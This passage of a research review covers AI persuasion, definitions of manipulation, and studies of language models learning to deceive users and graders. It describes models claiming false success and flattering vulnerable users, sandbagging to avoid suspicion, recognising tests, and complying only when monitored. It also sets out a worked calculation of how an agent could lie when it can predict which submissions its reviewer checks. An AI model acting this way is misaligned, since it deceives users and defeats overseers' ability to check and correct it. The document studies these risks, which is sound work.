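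The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Slowing it down also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people's views moved.

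The human persuaders who relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This is the study's closest test of whether attention to the other person's mind helps, and it depends on the persuaders' own reports. The coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims, which might mean they chose theirs better. But after adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

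They could not say why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make the case look strong. More claims might also make a person more likely to see the argument that matters to them. In that case, a persuader that makes 37 claims does not need to know which one will work. MindGames penalises this strategy because the wrong fact can undo the effect of the right one.

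Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making more false ones.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

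These effects mostly faded. In follow-ups, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were also paid to hold long text conversations with strangers, which few people would do with a political campaign.

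### Influence that needs no model of the target

o3 failed against the program but persuaded about half of the human targets while asking them little, so a low score on planning theory of mind is poor evidence that a model will have little influence on people. Influence does not prove planning either, so a developer who wants to know about both has to test them separately.

Persuasion by volume is mainly a risk when a system can hold long conversations with many people. Limiting replies to human length and speed, as in the experiment, might be one safeguard, but it would work only on services whose operators accepted the limit, and it would make ordinary answers slower and shorter. Checking the accuracy of claims would not restrict honest persuasion. Because the effects of a single conversation fade, the risk also depends heavily on how often people talk to the same system.

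Sharing more information is less useful to a planner that has something to hide. Suppose the reviewer would approve a flawed plan if she heard about its benefits but not about one failed test. A planner that told her everything it knew would not get her approval, just as the persuader in MindGames loses when it reveals all four facts. To get her approval, the planner has to work out what she already knows, what she cares about and which fact to leave out.

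o3's poor result in the hidden condition suggests that this was difficult for models of its generation when they had only a conversation to go on. An agent with access to the reviewer's emails, comments and past decisions, however, would be closer to the revealed condition, in which o3 beat the program about two times in three. Limiting what an agent can read about the people who check its work might therefore reduce its ability to deceive them, although it would also make the agent less useful to them.

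An agent can also mislead a reviewer without writing to her. Slater and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants another agent to take the blame for something it did wrong. It could make evidence against the other agent easy to find and suppress the rest. Their experiment shows that GPT-5 can often plan the belief-changing part of such a scheme in a simple world. However, they told it which beliefs to produce, so the result is not evidence that it would choose such a scheme on its own.

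Reviewers may also be harder to persuade than the people in these studies. Moore and colleagues suggest that someone who examines each message carefully is more like their program than a casual reader is. They expect humans to be better than o3 at persuading such a reader, but they have not yet tested this.

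## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

A rule against changing beliefs would forbid the planner's real test report along with its false claim, because any message worth sending changes what somebody believes. Designers who want to allow the report and forbid the claim need a different criterion.

### Deception and manipulation defined

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as intentionally leading a target to form or keep a belief that the agent thinks is false, in order to advance the agent's own goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires neither intention nor a goal, and counts a system as deceptive if its outputs systematically produce or maintain false beliefs. A language model that invents citations because its training rewarded fluent, scholarly-looking text deceives people only under the second definition. The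 second definition is easier to apply because nobody has to establish what the model intended, but it groups errors with planned lies, and the two need different remedies.

Manipulation need not involve a false belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, often by hiding the influencer's aims or bypassing careful thought. Persuasion can instead work through reasons the person can examine. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they depend on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Several also mention bypassing a person's reasoning. Susser and others use covertness to separate manipulation from coercion, since an open threat hides nothing.

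### Five marks and four cases

Four invented or familiar cases show how well each proposed mark works:

- A teacher tells a class that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. She knows this is wrong but thinks it will help them learn.
- A perfume advertisement shows a happy couple on a yacht and makes no claim about the perfume.
- A doctor who favours an operation says that 90 in 100 patients survive it, and does not add that 10 in 100 die.
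- The table-clearing robot drops bottles on purpose so that the person will take the wine glass away from it.

| Case | Creates a false belief | Intended | Target unaware of how it works | Bypasses reasoning | Leaves target worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes, for now | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Advertisement | Not necessarily | Yes | Partly | Yes | Perhaps |
| Doctor | No | Yes | Probably | Partly | Depends on the patient |
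| Robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A ban on false content would prohibit what the teacher does but allow the advertisement. If it covered only statements, it would also not apply to the robot, which says nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish *fabrication* (producing false content) from omission and from *pragmatic distortion*, in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis. The doctor's figure is true, and the patient can work out the other one. It misleads only if the patient draws a conclusion that the two figures together would not support.

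All four influencers intend their effect, so intent cannot distinguish the teacher from the robot, though it excludes accidents. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of intent by their co-author Ashton, with four conditions: the system has other options, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The planner in the reviewer example meets all four, because its calculation contains the options, the predicted effect and the payoff, and it can observe whether the reviewer approves. Establishing what a language model foresees is much harder. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it.

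A control incentive is easier to establish than intent. But a system may have a control incentive and not act on it, and a language model without one can still manipulate by imitating manipulative text from its training data.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion. People who know someone is trying to change their minds can consent or resist. But they may be only partly aware of the influence, as when viewers recognise an advertisement without knowing why a yacht makes them want perfume. Carroll and colleagues add that we can't measure this awareness just by asking, because people misunderstand the systems they use, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say it did. Many recommender systems would count as covert because few people understand them.

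Bypassed reasoning describes the advertisement well but doesn't fit the robot. Somebody who sees the robot drop three bottles and concludes that it is clumsy has reasoned well from staged evidence. The criterion can also be too broad. Kenton and others included it in their definition of manipulation, and acknowledged that the definition might cover a story that plays on the emotions.

A test based on harm does not rule out the robot's deception either, since the person is better off for it. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar problem with nudges, such as changing the default on organ-donor forms. This greatly increases registration because people tend to leave defaults alone. Anyone who objects to a beneficial nudge is objecting to the loss of autonomy. Judging harm also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If the comparison were with the person's original state,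 every change would count as harm, including learning the news.

No single criterion separates manipulation from legitimate influence, but a question that combines several is more useful: would the influence still work if the target knew how it worked and why the influencer chose it? Pupils can still learn from the planetary picture after hearing that it is a simplification. The patient may still agree to the operation after hearing both figures and the doctor's reasons. A real test report passes, but the false claim and the dropped bottles fail. The advertisement remains unclear, because the yacht may sell perfume even to people who know why it is there. The question therefore identifies deception more reliably than it identifies emotional pressure.

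### Whether an output was chosen to mislead

A false statement from an AI system is weak evidence that the system chose it for its effect on someone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and conceals the trade. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would call those runs deceptive, even though the two tosses are independent.

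Shkolnikov uses this to identify four mistakes in research on deception by language models:

- *Deferred commitment* means taking a later report as proof of an earlier hidden choice. If a model's only reply to "secretly choose a number" is "DONE", every run has reached the same internal state, so the number it names later need not be one it had already chosen.
- *Selection misattribution* means taking an output as the model's preference. Language models often pick each token partly at random, so they can produce a false answer while rating the true one higher.
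- *Utility misattribution* means calling a preference for a false answer deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading somebody contributed to it.
- *Emergence misattribution* means crediting the model with a deceptive strategy that its prompt or training data supplied.

Shkolnikov tested whether a model's tendency to conceal information depends on whether doing so would mislead somebody. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had acted on a tip about a merger and then had to say whether it had received non-public information. In one version, their manager knew nothing about the trade beyond their report. In the other, she already knew about the tip. Shkolnikov measured the scores the models gave to "yes" and "no" before either was selected. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know about the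 tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

This effect was 59 and 25 points when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. The result does show that the recipient's knowledge affects the answer, which could never happen with the coin-tossing machine. But even the larger effects do not show that the models reasoned about the manager's beliefs, since they may have learned from ordinary text that people conceal things from those who don't already know about them.

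Another comparison concerned where the strategy came from. Telling the models to attribute the trade to public analysis raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself. This is one independent researcher's preprint on two models, and some of its tests of financial motives failed their own checks. The strategy's origin doesn't change how badly the reviewer is misled, but it does affect whether the developer can fix the problem by deleting an instruction or has to retrain the model.

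### When the influence changes the standard

In a harm test, we judge influence by whether it leaves the target better or worse off. If the influence changes what the target wants, the result may depend on whether we use the old preferences or the new ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to represent this. A *dynamic-reward MDP* has the usual states *s* and actions *a*, together with a set of *cognitive states*, *θ*. Each *θ* covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The transition function gives the probability of the next physical state and the next cognitive state together:

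T(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

The agent's action can therefore change the reward function used to score its later actions. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, because somebody then has to decide which function to use.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates the next at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original preferences. We can complete the numbers by assuming that doing nothing is always worth 0.

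If Bob starts as a sceptic, showing him conspiracies at each of three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 when each step is scored by his preferences at the time. The total is 300 when every step is scored by his final preferences, and −300 when every step is scored by his original ones. The table shows what the system would do in this case under each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

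| Objective | Which preferences count | Shows Bob conspiracies? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | No | Preserves whatever he happened to want at first |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping him improve his preferences further |
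| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, with no change allowed to how they develop | No | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, with no look ahead | No | Performs worse and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All the sets he could have | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

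The initial-reward objective looks safe here only because Bob starts as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracies and would convert him back if he changed his mind. The objective can also push people away from the preferences it optimises. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him until he becomes one, then he finds that he hates the life. Under his new preferences, that life is worth −10 a step, but the assistant counts only his old preferences and keeps encouraging him. The natural-shifts objective, which resembles a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, fails in the same way.

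ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. A policy *π* is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable reward function rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[total *R*_θ under *π*] ≥ E[total *R*_θ under doing nothing], for every *θ*.

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it could not improve for any *θ* without making things worse for another. This permits teaching or therapy that the person would endorse before and after. But a single objection rules a policy out, and in Bob's case the sceptic's objection rules out everything except inaction.

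Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small constructed examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also do not prove that no other objective could do better. Their more general point, which is harder to avoid, is that the formalism leaves out what makes Bob's case disturbing. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he dreads at first and later loves, every number can stay the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate, because the mathematics does not determine this.

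The analysis, like path-specific objectives, assumes that designers know how people's preferences change and what "doing nothing" would mean. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without settling these questions.

### How far ahead the system plans

The planning *horizon* is the number of future steps that an objective counts. In Bob's case, limiting it prevents manipulation. Under real-time reward, *H* steps of conspiracies are worth 100(*H* − 2), so they beat doing nothing only if *H* is at least 3. A system also cannot learn any kind of influence that takes longer than its horizon to carry out.

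Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences, predictable effects and an irreversible change in the person. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, real-time reward will favour influence whenever the horizon is long enough, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs any initial loss.

But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clickbait headline gives the recommender a reward of 3 now but disillusions the user, so that each later recommendation gives only 1, while ordinary recommendations give 2 each. Clickbait then gives more reward over one step (3 against 2) but less over three (5 against 6). A recommender that planned over three steps instead of one would therefore give up clickbait, but it would also gain a reason to convert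 Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. No horizon is safe for every kind of influence, so designers have to consider which kinds are likely in their own product.

### Training on users' approval

This problem arises in practice when developers train chatbots on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by language models. They trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using these as positive and negative examples, then collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

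| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
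| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models did not need a long horizon. This is because the final-reward objective uses a rating that users give after the reply has already influenced them.

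Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers next made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the explicit signs of gullibility, as long as the text contained some other difference between the two groups.

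Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing in standard safety-training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce it in the therapy setting. They also used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and discard those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This helped more, though no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model trained on screened conversations stopped falsely claiming success, but it found a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, asking questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned to be harmful from borderline conversations that the screener had let through.

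Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change. In the therapy setting, the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original. Safety data improved some test scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the tests could have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though its training had included no written reasoning. A monitor looking for stated bad intentions would therefore have missed most cases. Comparing replies to two versions of a user that differ only in their traits is more informative, because it shows directly that vulnerability changes the advice. It still doesn't show that the model is planning, since a habit triggered by certain cues would produce the same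 pattern.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setup unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give ratings like the simulated ones, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers and code were correct. That study supports the general mechanism, though in a lower-stakes setting.

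Shi and colleagues' later survey helps explain why the tests missed so much. All 50 deception benchmarks they examined test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. A test for fabrication can catch a false booking confirmation but miss a discouraging remark about the weather, which may be true.

### Whether the target can defend itself

If developers cannot reliably train manipulation out, the target might try to recognise it by modelling the manipulator. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon describes a buyer and a seller who model each other. A buyer who knows that the seller is watching feigns interest in the item they like less, to hide which one they would pay more for. A seller who expects this hardly changes their beliefs about the buyer, whatever the buyer does. This keeps the seller from being fooled, but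 it also means they ignore honest information.

More reasoning about others can make it harder to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. In his work on *overmentalising*, Alon found that agents with deep models of others saw through bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. He compares this to paranoia, which researchers have often attributed to too little theory of mind.

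Deeper reasoning about other minds is also not a complete defence, because an agent that reasons to a fixed depth cannot correctly model one that reasons more deeply. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that does not require understanding the deceiver. The target uses its model of the other agent to predict that agent's behaviour, and an anomaly detector checks whether the actual behaviour fits. If it doesn't, the target stops trusting its model and switches to a defensive policy. In a zero-sum game, it plays to guarantee the best worst-case result. In a game with some common interest, it permanently stops cooperating.

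One of their test games shows why this can deter a cleverer opponent. In each round, a sender proposes how to split some money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. As an invented example, suppose there are ten rounds with 10 units to split in each. A sender who splits evenly earns 50, and one who takes 8 every time earns 80 if the receiver never objects. But if the receiver detects a mismatch after four rounds and refuses everything afterwards, that sender earns only 32. Splitting evenly earns the sender more as long as the receiver detects the mismatch within six rounds.

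Refusing also deprives the receiver of whatever it would have been offered, so the threat works only if the sender expects the receiver to carry it out. In simulations, Alon and colleagues found that the mechanism led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation. A deeper reasoner that knows about the detector can still exploit the receiver by staying just within the detector's limits. An honest sender with unusual habits may set the detector off, because it responds to surprising behaviour and cannot identify bad intent. A detector that is too sensitive makes the receiver refuse good offers, much as the overmentalising agents do.

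Saad and colleagues instead train a language model to reason about what a deceiver wants it to believe. They use a simplified version of the game Avalon, in which three Good players try to identify two Evil ones from votes, missions and discussion. Their AVCORP collection contains 5,000 remarks, almost all written by language models, from 250 games. It has labels for 37 tactics, including "truthful misdirection", and examples of an investigator's reasoning. When the investigator strongly suspects a player, it also considers what that player wants others to think.

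The best detector, trained from the small model Qwen3-8B, named exactly the two Evil players in 18 of 25 new games. Claude Opus 5.5 also succeeded in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Guessing would succeed in about four. Before this training, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 12 with the same prompt. The researchers trained this version of the detector only once, so small differences in these scores mean little.

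In 20 games between people, the same detector identified exactly the right pair in 7, up from 4 before training. Another version, trained without tactic labels, averaged 8 over three runs, the same as the untrained model with its prompt. But all the trained detectors improved on a round-by-round score that penalises both missed deceivers and false accusations. Saad and colleagues have not tested them outside Avalon.

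The difficulty that Alon's work identifies also does not arise in Avalon, because the investigator knows that exactly two of the other four players are deceiving it. The reviewer has no such guarantee. Suppose 1 submission in 100 is deceptive, and her detector flags 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and 10 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it flags 9 deceptive and 99 honest ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct. If she can rerun the tests herself, she does not need to work out what the planner wants her to believe, and she will also catch its honest mistakes.

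## When the overseer's judgement is part of the plan

An *overseer* is a person or system that monitors, grades, approves or corrects an AI agent. Examples include the reviewer, the automatic graders that score a model's outputs during training, and the monitors that watch agents at work. Misleading an overseer is more serious than misleading someone else, because the overseer is supposed to notice and correct the agent's other mistakes.

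### Why misleading an overseer can pay

The argument for expecting trouble has four steps, and each could fail.

| Step | In the reviewer example | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's score or freedom depends on a verdict | The plan is worth 10 only if the reviewer approves | Rewarding the agent for how the plan turns out |
| The verdict depends on what the overseer believes | She approves if she is confident | Rerunning the tests herself |
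| The agent can predict or affect that belief | A report makes her more confident | An agent that knows nothing about her and has not learned what works |
| Affecting it is sometimes cheaper than doing the work | A false claim costs 1 and real tests cost 3 | A high enough expected penalty |

The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists similar conditions: an incentive, the capability to deceive, and a trigger such as a gap in supervision. It claims that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive will inevitably do so when triggered. The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the reviewer example, a lie is worth 7 − *qL* and honest testing is worth 5, where *q* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the loss if caught. If *L* is 10, testing is the better choice when the chance of being caught is above one in five.

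That calculation assumes the planner can't tell which submissions the reviewer will check. Suppose she checks 30 per cent of them and always catches a false claim when she does. With *L* at 10, lying every time is worth 7 − (0.3 × 10) = 4, so the planner does better by testing, which is worth 5. But if something about a submission reveals whether she will check it, the planner can test the plans she will check and lie about the rest, which is worth (0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × 7) = 6.4 on average. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the planner lies only when it knows she won't check.

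A version of this argument doesn't require planning. If outputs that mislead the grader score well, training will reinforce them even in a model that has no representation of the grader.

### Learning to mislead an evaluator

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model with a reward that imitates people's judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The programming reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

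| Task | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward based on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual accuracy barely improved. Incorrect programs now often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs also became harder to read, so people depended more on testing. The reward didn't describe the evaluators, but training had favoured programs that pass light checking, and the evaluators' checking was light in the same way.

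In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models for the story questions never received the story. The model in training received only the story's opening, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. Because it could rarely learn to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded correct.

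They reran one of the three settings with a newer model, the full story and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text doesn't fully explain it. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

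The story results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead. But the faulty setup does show why it matters what the overseer can see. A grader without the story can reward only plausibility, and once the grader had the story, models could score well by answering correctly. Wen and colleagues similarly report that models they trained on correctness itself misled people far less often when the models were wrong. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the experiments with simulated users' ratings support that claim.

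### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour.

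They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents say that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer *f*).

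A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds first, so that a change can still show up in a style the model already uses nearly all the time.

The researchers had first tried documents about only one party's preference, but a model that learned what the grader liked could infer that users liked it too. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise that it was being tested. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

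To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. They then applied it to saved intermediate versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, but its choices between the other parties changed little.

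In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

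Because the researchers changed the beliefs and then observed the behaviour, this is better evidence of what drives a model than anything the model writes about itself. But the o3 checkpoints are unfinished versions of a model from 2025, and the upward trend was stronger in some tests than in others. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, possibly because they mention honesty so much.

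The promise test shows a model adapting to what it believes the grader wants, as Dragan's robot adapted to a person's chosen target, but not trying to change what the grader believes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that comes closer to showing this, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the company's report on the model's safety tests. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We can't tell from one transcript how common this is.

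*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also points to reinforcement learning as a cause. It studies models that satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its purpose. On average across models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased this behaviour on all but one of the evaluations. The trained models also wrote more about relevant factors, but they may only have started to state reasoning that earlier models left out.

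### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing or observing it. It gives an agent the information that made selective lying advantageous in the reviewer example.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, tracked o3's written reasoning through part of its reinforcement learning. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero in tests of ordinary capabilities. Metagaming, the post's broader term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story, increased in both kinds of test.

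In a task where the model could falsify a log, metagaming increased while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just writing more about everything. The effect also depended on the incentive. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, and its references to evaluation increased during training. When they said instead that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, they found no such increase.

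The effects of later training, which included alignment training, are harder to interpret. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, and the researchers could not yet tell which. But in the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

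A model can also register that it is in a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could separate real chatbot conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At its best layer in every model, the probe correctly ranked a random conversation against a random benchmark question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

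A language-model judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs. The probe's score barely predicted which outputs would mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. But pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made several models mention testing more often, so the direction has some effect on what they write.

The probe may partly be detecting differences in subject and style between real conversations and benchmark questions. But a model could use any reliable difference between tests and ordinary use as a cue. The distinction was present in the Olmo models before any fine-tuning, and it became clearer when developers trained them on example responses. Developers therefore can't expect to prevent evaluation awareness just by keeping graders and tests out of later training.

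Reports on newer models describe the same problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and says the model does not always verbalise either. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in prior models. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These results are hard to compare because they depend on the tests and on what each evaluator counts as awareness.

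Recognising a test does not determine how a model will behave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming alongside both aligned and misaligned actions, and in several tests misaligned actions remained common as metagaming increased. A model can also recognise a test but be wrong about which answer the testers want.

### Complying only when watched

If a developer scores only monitored behaviour, a model that always follows a rule earns the same reward as one that follows it only when observed. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of model training would produce. They used invented documents and example tasks to give Kimi K2.6, an open model, four traits: it aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, acted on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases, and knew how oversight works. The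 training material never showed a model behaving differently when observed.

They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful to some users. A file in the working environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. According to the rule document, a violation found in review could halt the deployment. Training included only monitored sessions and rewarded both good work and compliance.

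The researchers measured the *oversight flip*, the rate of compliance when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored.

| Task | What the rule requires | Flip before reinforcement learning | Flip after, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Steer every user to the paid plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Code | Leave type errors unfixed for free users | 1 point | 61 points |
| Sensitive questions | Withhold the answer or use a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

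The model's written reasoning changed too. Before this training, it gave oversight as a reason for complying in 2 to 26 per cent of monitored sessions, depending on the task, and afterwards in 92 to 100 per cent. In one example from before the reinforcement learning, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the harm to future users if the company took the model out of service.

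This model's behaviour when monitored had stopped predicting its behaviour when unmonitored. Many people would prefer the unmonitored behaviour here, since the model recommends the cheaper plan that suits the user, but the same could happen with a less benign goal.

Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the result. A control model that went through the same reinforcement learning without the implanted traits showed no oversight-dependent behaviour in two of the tasks. It showed some in the third, where its reasoning was mostly about following the policy. The traits therefore seem to matter, but the control had also received much less training beforehand, and the researchers could not tell which of the two explained the difference.

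The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose traits that they expected to lead to this behaviour, and worded each task partly to bring it out. The flip varied a lot between runs and was only 2 points in one of them. They trained for just 20 steps, and in some runs the flip had begun to shrink. The behaviour carried over between the three tasks but not to an independent test in which a model could hide a recommendation that it be replaced. Reinforcement learning reduced that kind of concealment from 13 per cent to between 4.5 and 11 per cent. The whole result appeared in one other model and part of it in a second, but it did not appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

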